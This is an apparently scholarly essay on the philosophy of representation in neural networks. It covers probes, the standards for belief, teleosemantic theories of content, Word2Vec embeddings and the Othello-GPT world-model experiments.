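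Other evidence suggests that a model sometimes doesn't use the information a probe finds in its activations. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) discusses cases in which a probe and the model's own answers disagree about whether a statement is true. The probe tends to be more accurate, and some researchers concluded that the models were lying. Liu and colleagues ask whether the disagreement could arise in other ways. One simple possibility is that the model's activations contain the right information but the process that produces its answer doesn't use it. To test this, researchers would have to reverse the state that the probe reads and see whether the answer changes.

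### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four standards that a state must meet before we should call it a belief:

- *Accuracy*: the state mostly gets things right.
- *Coherence*: its values for different statements fit together logically.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the state works for every subject.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state when it decides what to write.

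If a probe reads a probability of 0.9 for "The bridge is out" and 0.8 for "The bridge is not out", the state fails on coherence, because the two should add up to 1. A state fails on uniformity if we need one probe to read it for geography and a different one for chemistry. Herrmann and Levinstein argued in 2024 that existing methods did not meet all four standards.

The standards are stricter than the three tests because they apply specifically to belief. A state could represent whether a subject is singular or plural without being a belief. Requiring perfect coherence seems too strict, since people often hold inconsistent beliefs, but a state that doesn't process negation correctly is very different from a human belief.

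Degrees of belief are also hard to measure. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that none of the usual methods is reliable. If you ask a chatbot how sure it is that the bridge is closed, chance affects the number it gives. If you ask many times and count the answers, the result depends on settings the user can change. You could look at the probability the model assigns to the word "yes", but a high probability for a word isn't the same as confidence in the claim it is used to make.

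### Do large models converge on one reality?

According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, large networks are converging on a model of one underlying reality. The evidence for this comes from comparing networks with each other. Huh and colleagues named the hypothesis after Plato, who thought the things we see are imperfect copies of a more basic reality.

Huh and colleagues compared networks by how similar each network's activations are for different pairs of inputs. Two networks can't be compared unit by unit, because they may have different numbers of units, and nothing makes the fifth unit of one correspond to the fifth unit of the other. For each network *f*, a function K_f(x, y), called a kernel, measures how similar the network's activations are for two inputs x and y. An image network might give pictures of a dog and a fox a similarity of 0.8, and pictures of a dog and a bridge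 0.1. If a language model gives captions for the same pictures 0.7 and 0.2, the two sets of similarities largely match. Huh and colleagues measured alignment as the average match over many inputs.

Chance matches become more common as networks grow. Suppose a network is shown ten photographs, five of them of dogs, and each unit fires or stays silent at random, like a coin toss. Each unit then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of firing for exactly the five dogs. About ten units in a network of 10,000 will look like perfect dog detectors, and almost a thousand will in a network of a million. Gröger and colleagues corrected for a more sophisticated version of this problem and called the more local agreement that remained "Aristotelian".

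As Landau and Keren argue, even real alignment would leave open what the networks' states are about, so it can't reveal a shared mistake. If two networks both encode foxes exactly as they encode dogs, they agree about foxes, but we can't tell from this whether both mistake foxes for dogs or both represent a category that includes foxes. Alignment also doesn't show that either network uses the encoding.

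Landau and Keren note that one can also read the hypothesis more modestly, as saying that networks converge on similar statistical models of whatever produced their data. Alignment is the right kind of evidence for that claim. To conclude that the networks represent reality, researchers would have to learn what particular states do inside each network.

### Representing or looking things up?

A language model might not need representations if, as some critics say, it only memorises patterns in its training data and reproduces them. Yetman interprets these critics as claiming that a model is a look-up table, which finds its answers in a stored list, as Block's machine does. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. Similarly, if models are look-up tables, they should fail on cases unlike anything in their training data.

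Some networks succeed on cases that differ from the examples they were given. Othello-GPT, a network that learned a board game from lists of moves, kept making legal moves in positions that researchers had removed from its training data. Yetman's other main example is an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022). They gave a language model 60 examples that paired colour names with codes for the amounts of red, green and blue. All the examples came from one part of the spectrum, and the model then had to name colours from another part. The right name was among its first three choices 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the codes and names were paired at random. This score may underestimate the model's ability, because "wine" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "dark red".

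The model might have memorised real colour codes from the internet. Patel and Pavlick therefore moved all the colours together, so that each name had a new code but the relations among the colours stayed the same. The model was right 36% of the time. Memorised codes would not have helped, and Yetman concludes that the model had probably learned how colours are related to each other. With a success rate this low, other processes could explain much of the model's behaviour, but Yetman claims only that representations are responsible for *some* of what models do.

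A defender of look-up could say that the table is approximate. A translation program might store "kitten" with the French word *chaton* and match each new word to the stored word that shares the most letter pairs with it. It would then translate "kitty" correctly without having seen it before. Yetman replies that such a program compares the input with stored representations of the input's features, so approximate look-up is just one way of representing things. That may be right about letter pairs, but the program still has nothing that represents kittens. Yetman leaves open whether language models represent anything beyond text.

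The writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, meaning it stores a compressed version of what people have written. Yetman accepts the comparison but thinks compression may be how a model forms representations, since it can't store everything and has to keep what is useful for prediction.

Yetman agrees that behaviour can't settle whether a system represents something. Suppose Maha is driving home when her partner asks her to pick up their children from school. She has never driven there from where she is. If she arrives, she may have used a map, tried every road, or turned right at every corner and been lucky. To find out which, we have to look at what guided her.

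One way to test whether a network represents something is to change its activations and see how its output changes. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activations in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that occurred with mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum strength, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and even said that it *was* the bridge. This shows that the pattern can influence what the model says in a way that fits its supposed content, but it is weaker evidence about what the pattern does at ordinary strengths.

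Yetman's own conditions for representation resemble the first two tests but leave out the third. Yetman argues that being wrong doesn't explain failure, so a test for representation doesn't need to include it. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down will get lost, while a map that has only the highways right is good enough for someone who stays on them. These examples show that accuracy and success don't always go together. But the third test requires only that a state *can* be wrong, and we couldn't describe the second map as wrong about the side streets unless it represented them. Without the third test, it is hard to see why the shower valve wouldn't count as representing the position of the handle.

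## Does training give a network's states functions, and which ones?

Probes and interventions can show that a network uses some information, but not what would make one of its states wrong. Millikan bases the standard for error on a state's proper function, the effect for which earlier things of its kind were kept or copied. Networks don't descend from ancestors as frogs do, so any such functions their states have probably come from training.

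### Learning by small corrections

Gradient descent is the name for the small, repeated changes to the weights that lower a network's loss. Take the invented unit that fires for dogs, and the weight *w* that connects it to the alarm. For each photograph, the network calculates a probability *p* that there is a dog. The target *t* is 1 if someone labelled the photograph "dog" and 0 otherwise. With the usual loss function, the correction is:

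*change in w = η × a × (t − p)*

Here *a* is the unit's activation and η, the learning rate, is a small number that keeps each weight change small. Suppose η is 0.1. If the unit fires (*a* = 1) at a dog and *p* is 0.3, the weight goes up by 0.07. If it fires at a fox and *p* is 0.4, the weight goes down by 0.04. If it doesn't fire, *a* is 0 and the weight doesn't change. So if the weight ends up large, that is because the unit tended to fire at dogs the network would otherwise have missed. This history is very close to what Dretske meant by a structuring cause.

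Training resembles natural selection less closely. In a population of animals, many versions of a trait exist at once, and the better ones leave more descendants. Gradient descent usually works on a single network, and calculates which way a slight change to the weights would move the loss, without trying out rival settings. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this the crucial difference, since mutations are random and changes to weights are not. They don't think it matters for theories like Millikan's, because either process gives us a goal and a way to distinguish normal from abnormal pursuit of it.

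The difference may matter for explaining why a feature is there. A wing shape spreads because wings of that shape have already helped birds to fly. But when a weight moves from 0.20 to 0.27, no network with the new setting has yet processed a photograph, so the setting's own success can't explain why it is there. The unit's firing at a dog, which really happened, does explain it. And the weight will stay near 0.27 only if training on later photographs doesn't move it away.

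Training also doesn't copy anything. Jacob (2015), in *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, explains Millikan's functions by the "continued reproduction (survival or proliferation)" of earlier examples. If survival is enough, a weight that lasts through training qualifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar proposal by Justin Garson, in which selection occurs when some things last longer than others, even if none of them multiply. He wanted to let connections in the brain acquire functions this way. Engineers do copy whole networks and discard versions that perform badly, but a choice among five versions is little evidence of which of a million units made the difference.

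### Is being kept enough?

In 1973, Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. This definition gives functions to trained weights, but it also gives one to the grip of a man who can't let go of an electrified pole because of the current. The function of his grip would be to let electricity run through him. Shea's chapter *Functions for Representation* gives the similar example of a gas hose that keeps leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to fix it.

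Shea avoids such results because only the stabilising processes on his list can create functions, and he counts contributing to survival as one of them only for organisms. Gradient descent looks like a different process on the list, learning from feedback. Shea also allows for learning in which a near miss makes success more likely next time, as happens when a network's loss falls a little.

Shea also doesn't require the feedback to benefit the learner. People in experiments learn to press a key for points, and we can explain the habit by the points without explaining why people want them. A rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate its brain's reward centres also acquires a new function, although this doesn't help it survive. So a network can acquire functions on Shea's account even though it has no needs, while on Dretske's the lack of needs might prevent this.

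Wright later required the effect to be a good one, and a critic could say that a lower loss is good only for the engineers. But a standard of error requires a reason to count some responses as failures, and it isn't obvious that anyone must also benefit. Training provides such a reason, because it weakened the connections that led to false alarms. Shea regards cases like the rat's as marginal, although he still counts their content as genuine. He thinks content explains the most in animals, where learning, survival and evolution usually favour the same behaviour.

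### What the engineers wanted

A simpler explanation of why a dog alarm is for detecting dogs is that someone built it for that. Millière and Buckner mention designers' intentions as a possible source of functions in artificial systems. Shea accepts this source but adds that any resulting content is derived, since it depends on what the designer had in mind.

Perhaps all of a network's functions are like this. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a state can be about something if training selected it because the information it carried helped the system succeed. One reader, Wojciech Kryszak, replied that people also tune ordinary controllers, such as those that keep a machine at a steady speed or temperature, until they work. In both cases, people judge what counts as success.

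But engineers' intentions and a network's training can imply different functions. Suppose engineers want a dog detector, but the firm that labels their photographs has marked every fox as a dog. Training now strengthens the unit's connection to the alarm whenever the unit fires at a fox. An alarm for a fox is a mistake by the standard of the engineers' intentions, even though the unit is doing what it should by the standard of its training history. The engineers' intentions determine what the alarm is for, but the engineers probably never thought about this unit. Similarly, shepherds decide which dogs to breed, but a dog's tendency to circle sheep spreads because of what it does, even in dogs whose owners have never noticed it.

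### Two networks with the same weights

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces an exact duplicate of him, now called Swampman. Swampman would greet Davidson's friends and discuss his work. *What Really Lives in the Swamp* sets out the critics' objection that representation can't require a history of selection, because Swampman has no such history and yet his thoughtful answers seem to show that he has representations. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) calls it "an arguably bad result" if such a creature's states have no content.

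In a machine version of this case, engineers train a small classifier with 1,000 weights, each stored in 8 bits. The weights have 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸, but a random number generator elsewhere happens to produce exactly the same ones. Both networks would respond to every photograph with the same activations, and no probe or intervention could tell them apart.

On Millikan's theory, the trained network's states may have content, but the accidental network's have none. Dretske would agree that the accidental network represents nothing, although its unit carries as much information about dogs as the trained network's does. Dennett would treat the networks alike if they had the same job, because we could predict them equally well. Fodor would also treat them alike, because only their present dispositions matter on his theory.

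Shea thinks a system that comes into existence by accident can acquire functions later. He imagines two such monkeys, one that reaches for grapes and one that always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. He thinks neither monkey's reaching is right or wrong at first. Once reaching for grapes has fed the first monkey and feedback has reinforced the habit, the reaching has a function. The accidental network couldn't acquire functions this way if its weights were frozen. Someone would have to train it further, or people would have to start copying it because it was good at finding dogs.

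Shea also argues for requiring a history. Suppose a hardware fault changes one weight in each network, and both begin to sound the alarm for foxes. In the trained network, this is a malfunction, because training had weakened the response to foxes. In the accidental network, nothing makes the old setting right and the new one wrong. We could stipulate that the old setting was right, but then the standard would come from us.

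This is a good reason to think that error depends on history. It is much less clear that history belongs in an explanation of how either network works, since someone who worked out how the accidental network sorts photographs would also have worked out how the trained one does. Rosa Cao observes that history-based theories also fit awkwardly with how neuroscientists and psychologists work, because they posit representations freely.

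The intuition that Swampman has thoughts isn't decisive against the view that a state's content depends on its history. A piece of paper that formed by chance as an exact copy of a dollar bill wouldn't be money, even if it worked in a vending machine. But the comparison also shows that defenders of the historical view have to accept, much as Dretske did, that a state's content, like a bill's value, makes no difference to what happens next.

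Landau and Keren argue that because no language model evolved biologically, a theory that relied on evolution alone would rule out content in all of them. Theories on which learning can also give states functions avoid this result.

### Why a predictor may do more than predict

A state in a language model may have the function of tracking whether a subject is singular, because that is how it reduced errors in predicting tokens during training. Millière and Buckner think that next-token prediction puts strong pressure on a model to track the grammatical roles of words. People often say that a language model "only predicts tokens". As an argument about functions, this means that training kept whatever reduced prediction error, so nothing in the model has any other function. This argument is another case of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

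Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment that shows how little we can learn about a network from its training objective. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers the way we add hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first it memorised its training examples, getting all of them right and most new sums wrong. Later it learned a general method, placing the numbers around a circle and adding them there, and the memorised answers disappeared. The objective at both stages was to give the right answer, so nobody could have told from the objective which method the network was using.

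### What a word vector is about

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a consumer-based theory like Millikan's to Word2Vec, Tomáš Mikolov's 2013 algorithm for turning words into lists of numbers. According to an abstract for a talk at Umeå University, Word2Vec is a relatively simple starting point because it has no attention mechanism and no later stage of training.

Word2Vec gives each word a list of numbers, called its embedding. In one version, the program goes through a large text and looks at the few words on either side of each word. It learns to distinguish these real neighbours from words drawn at random. Each word has an embedding **v** and a second list **u**, which the program uses when the word appears as a neighbour. To compare two words, it multiplies the matching numbers, adds the results to get **u** · **v**, and turns the sum into a probability:

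*P(real neighbour) = 1 / (1 + e^(−**u** · **v**))*

Suppose the embedding of "bridge" is (2, 1). If the neighbour list for "river" is (1.5, 0.5), the sum is 3.5 and the probability is 0.97. If the list for "teaspoon" is (−1, −0.5), the sum is −2.5 and the probability is 0.08. When the program reads that somebody dropped a teaspoon on a bridge, gradient descent adjusts the embedding of "bridge" and the neighbour list for "teaspoon" to raise the second probability a little. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the method is the same.

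On Millikan's theory, an embedding's content is what has to be true for its consumer, the process that uses it, to succeed. The consumer here is the step that calculates the probability. It succeeds with "bridge" and "river" if the two words tend to appear together, whether or not bridges cross rivers. If the text came from a country where every bridge crossed a dry valley, but people always mentioned rivers when they talked about bridges, 0.97 would still be a good answer.

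Mallory therefore concludes that embeddings describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. He also classes them as pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe and direct. Presumably an embedding directs by determining which neighbouring words the program will predict.

He also argues that embeddings satisfy Millikan's conditions for an iconic representation, in which changes to the representation correspond to changes in what it represents, as in the bee's dance. In the best-known example with embeddings, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives something close to "queen". Goldstein and Levinstein cite this as a sign that embeddings can capture relations like those among the things they represent. But if Mallory is right, the step from "man" to "woman" corresponds to a change of context, such as more uses of "she" nearby, so the arithmetic could work without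 any embedding being about women or queens.

Mallory also distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features. One reason to be careful here is that if we rotate all the lists together, as if turning a map, every number changes but every sum **u** · **v** stays the same, so the program makes the same predictions. The third number in an embedding, for example, therefore need not stand for anything by itself.

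On any consumer-based theory, an embedding's content could change with its consumer. Suppose engineers put the finished embeddings into a translation program and train it until its translations are correct. The numbers would be the same, but their new consumer would succeed under different conditions. A chatbot's layers are also different consumers, so we can't assume that Mallory's conclusion about Word2Vec applies to chatbots.

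### Dogs, fur or pixels?

Even when we know the consumer, the content may not be settled. Suppose the dog unit works by detecting the texture of fur, which it recognises from certain patterns of pixels. In the training photographs, dogs, fur and these patterns always went together. Which of them the unit represents affects which of its responses are mistakes:

| Content | Fires at a fur coat | Stays silent at a shaved dog | Fires at an altered photograph of a bridge |
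|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |
| The texture of fur | Correct | Correct | Mistake |
| A pattern of pixels | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The altered photograph is an adversarial image. Someone has changed its pixels, too slightly for people to notice, so that the network labels the bridge "dog". If the unit represents a pattern of pixels, its response is accurate, because the image contains that pattern, although we would naturally call it an error. The training history may support this reading, since responding to such patterns reduced the loss if they also occurred in photographs of dogs.

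As with the frog, Neander's approach would favour what the unit responds to, such as the fur, and Millikan's would favour what made the response useful. But during training, a response was useful when it matched the label. Strictly, Millikan's approach might therefore give us "someone labelled this photograph 'dog'". That is a fact about the data, much like the content Mallory finds in embeddings. We would have a better case for "dog" if engineers kept this version of the network because it found real dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about models that take in images. Processing pixels isn't enough for a model to represent anything beyond patterns of pixels, unless training selected its states for carrying information about something else.

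Frances Egan wouldn't expect the network's history to single out one row of the table. She rejects what she calls the received view, on which a state has its content essentially and would be a different type of state if its content were different. On her account, a computational theory specifies which mathematical function a mechanism computes. Talk of dogs or fur is a gloss on that theory, and the gloss depends partly on what we want to explain. The unit computes the same function of the pixels in all three rows. Someone who wants to know whether the alarm will protect postmen has reason to call the unit a dog detector, while someone defending the alarm against adversarial images has reason to talk about pixels.

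Egan's view also makes Swampman less troubling. The trained and accidental networks compute the same function, and if we use them for the same purpose, the same gloss will suit both. But our purposes are themselves thoughts with content, so they can't give all thoughts their content. Egan can reply that the gloss isn't part of the scientific theory, which needs only the mathematics and the mechanism's surroundings. This reply is convincing for one unit in a classifier, but it is harder to accept for the driver's belief about the bridge, which seems to have been about the bridge before any psychologist took an interest in it.

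The unit might instead have a definite content that we have no word for. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a network's states may be partly or wholly "alien", because its training and its conditions for success are so unlike ours. The dog unit might track a mixture of fur, leashes and lawns that predicted the label better than any of them did alone. That could explain why it fired at five foxes, if they were on lawns. The unit should then respond less reliably to dogs on boats, which researchers could test by showing the network photographs of them.

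After each surprise, researchers can redefine the content so that the unit's firing counts as correct, which brings back the disjunction problem. To avoid this, they have to base the content on what reduced the loss during training, not on whatever makes the unit fire now. Firing at a fox on a lawn might then be correct, but firing at an altered bridge would still be a mistake if the training photographs contained nothing like the alteration.

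## When does a network contain a model of the world?

The dog unit is a single state that represents at most one fact about one photograph. The dots on a map, by contrast, are arranged in the same way as the towns they represent, though they don't look like towns. A driver can therefore use them to plan a trip the mapmaker never thought of. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists believe that some mental representations work like maps. Researchers who ask whether a network contains a "world model" usually have something similar in mind.

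### Four towns and four states

A structural correspondence is a mapping from internal states to outside things that preserves a pattern of relations. In symbols, a mapping *m* preserves a relation if, for any two internal states *a* and *b*:

*R(a, b) if and only if S(m(a), m(b))*

Here R is a relation between the states and S is a relation between the things. Take an invented network that plans deliveries. Two of its units take these values when it processes the name of a town:

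| Town | Position (km east, km north) | Activations of the two units |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Borley | (0, 30) | (2, 4) |
| Corton | (40, 30) | (6, 4) |
| Denby | (40, 0) | (6, 1) |

Ashby is 30 km from Borley, and their states are 3 apart. Borley is 40 km from Corton, and their states are 4 apart. Ashby is 50 km from Corton in a straight line, and their states are √(4² + 3²) = 5 apart. One unit of distance between states always corresponds to 10 km. The two relations here are physical distance and distance between network states. They can be of quite different kinds because only the pattern has to match, as Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*

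Turning the map upside down swaps Ashby with Corton and Borley with Denby. Every distance still matches, so the distances alone don't determine which state stands for Ashby. The same four states also correspond to the corners of a 3-by-4-foot table.

We can nearly always find a correspondence if we can also choose the relation. For example, there are 24 ways to pair four different numbers with four towns, and one of them puts the numbers in the same order as the towns' populations. We could do the same with the towns' altitudes or their mayors' ages. If this kind of correspondence were enough for representation, almost everything would represent almost everything else.

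Most defenders of such theories therefore add that the system has to exploit the correspondence. Williams divides this condition into two. First, later processing must be sensitive to the relation among the internal states. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and someone could probably match their shades to something in the animal's surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to the difference between two shades. Second, the system's success must depend on how good the correspondence is. The distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and the frog might use those states, but the asteroids don't affect whether the frog catches food.

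We can test the delivery network for both. Suppose we move Denby's state from (6, 1) to (3, 1), which puts it 1 unit from Ashby's. If later layers use the distances, the network should now plan as though Denby were 10 km from Ashby, and its routes should get longer. If the routes stay the same, the network wasn't using the correspondence. The altered state would also misrepresent the distance, which is really 40 km, so exploited correspondence allows for misrepresentation.

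The standard example from biology is the rat's place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each respond when the rat is in a certain location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other. In several models of route-planning, the rat's brain can run this network "offline", independently of where the rat is now, and use the connections to find a short way to a goal.

### Two definitions of a world model

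"World model" has no agreed definition. Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul define world models as "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representations" of real things, their relations and what happens to them. Their full definition, which Melanie Mitchell quotes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, adds that the representations capture real processes abstractly and in a form that is efficient to compute with. "Structure-preserving" means that the structure of the representations corresponds to the structure of what they represent, and "behaviorally efficacious" means that the system uses this correspondence. Millière and Buckner build on this with a deliberately minimal definition, which is enough for most purposes. They define a world model as an internal structure that preserves relations in some domain and on which the system's success in that domain depends.

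Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, are stricter about trivial cases. They start with a world *W*, such as a living room, and an observation process α, such as the camera on a robot vacuum cleaner. The network turns the camera's images into activations with a function *f₁*. The activations contain a model of the world if some simple function *g* reads off from them what a simple description φ of the world would give:

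*g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)*

For the vacuum cleaner, φ(w) might be the robot's position on a floor plan. The word "simple" does a lot of work here, because a complicated enough *g* could calculate the position by itself. Usually *g* is a linear probe. Three further conditions rule out uninteresting cases:

- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read the same thing off the raw input.
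- It is *emergent* if no simple function could read it off the output, so that the task doesn't force the network to have it.
- It is *causal* if its value predictably affects some aspect of what the network does.

If engineers gave our delivery network each town's coordinates, its map would not be learned. The dog unit is not emergent, because a network that has to answer "dog" must have something inside it that corresponds to that answer. Being learned and being emergent are sensible criteria for deciding which discoveries are surprising, but they are less convincing as conditions for representation, since a car's navigation system has a map even though the manufacturer installed it.

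The definition also depends on what happens inside the network, not just on how well it performs. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves in a table, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg don't want to say that such a program has a model of the game, however well it does. The definition is less demanding in another respect, since a network must represent the current state of the world but doesn't have to be able to work out what would happen if it took some action.

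### Othello-GPT

Two people play Othello on a 64-square board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player must place a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs, and then turn those discs over. A move can change discs on the far side of the board, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

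Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on such lists and called it Othello-GPT. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move (the four in the centre are full from the start). Nobody gave it the rules or told it that C4 is next to B4. One version learned from championship games, and another from 20 million games in which a program had picked legal moves at random, so it could learn which moves were legal but not strategy. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of this network, reports that it has 25.3 million parameters, which is far fewer than a chatbot has.

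After training on the random games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was only 0.02%. They note that different moves can lead to the same position, so the test games may have included boards that also arose in training. But the network's input consists only of moves, and the test sequences were not in its training data.

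They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, only a few percentage points better than on an untrained network. Non-linear probes got 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

That left a doubt, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises in its review of the evidence: perhaps the non-linear probe worked out the board and the network had not. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed it by changing the question. They asked whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was. These are the best accuracies they report for any layer:

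| Method | Categories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the most common state of that square at that move | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

An example shows why the categories matter. Suppose an activation is +1 when a disc is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours". For a black disc that nobody turns over, the activation will be +1 on Black's turn, −1 on White's, then +1 again. To identify the disc as black, a probe has to treat +1 as black on odd moves and as white on even ones. A linear probe can't do this because it only adds up its inputs with fixed weights, but a non-linear probe can. The first successful probes were non-linear, and they had been converting the network's "mine" and "yours" into "black" and "white".

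The rule for legal moves is the same for both players, so a network that encodes pieces as "mine" and "yours" needs to learn it only once. Black and white are the more obvious categories to someone looking at the game, and if researchers had tried only those, they might still believe that the network had no simple representation of the board.

### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the information that the probes can read. They changed its activations until the probe read one square differently, such as E6 as black instead of white, and then let the network continue. They counted as errors both the squares it wrongly predicted as legal on the altered board and the legal squares it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it, both measured against the altered board.

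Nanda and colleagues did about as well with a much simpler edit. They added a "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" vector, which reduced the average from 2.73 errors to 0.02.

One reader of Mitchell's essay objected that all this might still be statistics. Any list of moves determines a board, so anything that tracks the moves well enough will also correlate with the board. The best answer comes from another part of the original experiment, in which Li and colleagues edited the activations to match 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach. The network could not have learned which moves usually follow such boards, yet it averaged 0.06 errors in predicting their legal moves, against 2.59 without the edit. We would expect this if the network calculates legal moves from an encoded board, but it is hard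 to explain if the network only continues familiar sequences.

Othello-GPT therefore exploits a structural correspondence, as Millière and Buckner conclude. Under a historical theory, its states can also have a function, since encoding the board presumably helped to reduce the loss. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares ordinary training with "myopic" training, in which the error at each move adjusts only the processing at that move, not the earlier processing that later moves draw on. The myopic network encoded the board much less, so encoding the board may help partly by reducing the computation needed later in the game. But the myopic network also trained less stably and never performed as well, and the paper recommends more experiments.

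### One procedure or many small rules?

Othello-GPT doesn't seem to track the board as a programmer would, with one short procedure that starts from the new disc, goes out in each of eight directions, and turns over any discs between the new one and the next disc of the same colour. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, mention a unit that roughly follows this rule: if someone has just played A4, and there are discs on B4 and C4, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule must sometimes be wrong, because D4 can be empty, and other units then have to outweigh this one.

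Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each unit, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of questions such as "Is D1 theirs?" and "Is E2 mine?", to predict how strongly the unit would fire. For 913 of the 2,048 units in layer 5, the tree accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the unit's firing. Some of these units detect a pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as a diagonal line of the opponent's discs with one of the player's own at the end.

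They then switched off the units for one pattern at a time. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of those where a different pattern did. So the units do what their rules suggest, but the network usually has another way to find the move. The rest of the layer may work in a more distributed way, and Singh and colleagues cite research on mechanisms that track flipped discs across the whole board and don't fit short rules.

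The network doesn't always seem to need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues expected it to work out the position in its earlier layers and the legal moves afterwards, but from about the middle of the game, it often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. As the board fills up, more of the empty squares are legal, so a shortcut may be enough. Yet edits to the encoded board still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988, so the network apparently uses the board and the shortcuts together.

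Millière and Buckner describe the result as a "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules that together give a reliable answer. This is evidence against the idea that the network found one compact algorithm for the game, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it represents the board. Even the official rule for legal moves amounts to a list of alternatives, since a move is legal if it captures something in at least one direction. Whether the network represents the board depends on whether its many small rules write to and read from a shared encoding of the squares, and the edits suggest that to a large extent they do.

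### How much of the board did it have to work out?

A probe's accuracy can overstate how much the network has computed. Each move names a square, so the list of moves is enough to tell which squares have discs and, if the players alternate, who placed them. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with a baseline that assumes no disc is ever flipped. Only accuracy above this baseline shows that the network has computed the effects of the moves. The paper finds the strongest support for a world model when the probes classify discs as "mine" or "yours".

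It also reports that the network predicted a legal move in 99.94% of positions, but in only 98.67% of those after a pass, when a player has no legal move and the opponent goes again. The lists don't mark passes, and a pass breaks the alternation of turns that "mine" and "yours" depend on. If a probe showed that the network had reversed "mine" and "yours" when it predicted an illegal move after a pass, and swapping them back corrected the prediction, that would be a clear case of misrepresentation.

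In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' states to the board without supervision, and found that the models had learned very similar features, so the first result is unlikely to be a quirk of one network. But as with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, similarity between networks doesn't show that any of them uses the features, so the edits remain the more important evidence.

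### Taxi routes and orbits

A network can also do its task well even when its behaviour is not consistent with any possible world. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks almost always proposed turns that the streets allowed. The researchers then asked what street map would be consistent with all the proposed turns.

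Their test uses the fact that a driver's options depend on where she is, not on how she got there. Two routes that end at the same corner, with the same destination still ahead, should allow the same continuations, while routes that end at different corners should differ in at least one. The networks broke these rules often enough that the reconstructed map contained streets that don't exist, some passing over others like flyovers. The networks also performed badly when the researchers forced them to take detours.

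In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues asked what a network carries over to a new task. One experiment concerned planets. Newton's law says that the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them:

*F = G m₁m₂ / r²*

A transformer trained on simulated orbits learned to predict where the planets would go next. But after a little more training to predict the forces, it gave answers that didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation.

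They tried something similar with Othello. They took networks that already predicted legal moves and trained them on small sets of new, randomly generated outputs. If a network relies on the board, it should generalize from the new outputs by giving the same answer for any two lists of moves that lead to the same position. The networks made legal moves nearly all the time, but they didn't use the board in this way.

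This is consistent with the earlier edits. The edits show that Othello-GPT uses an encoded board to find legal moves, and the later test shows that such networks don't automatically use the board for other purposes. Othello-GPT's board seems to be less versatile than a city map, which someone can use for deliveries, for sightseeing or for guessing where a flood will spread.

### Is an incoherent map still a map?

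The taxi networks could have had a map despite their errors, as the example of the four towns shows. After we moved Denby's state, the distances among the other three towns were still right, and the network could still use them. We would say that it had a map with Denby in the wrong place. If a single error meant that something was not a representation, misrepresentation would be impossible.

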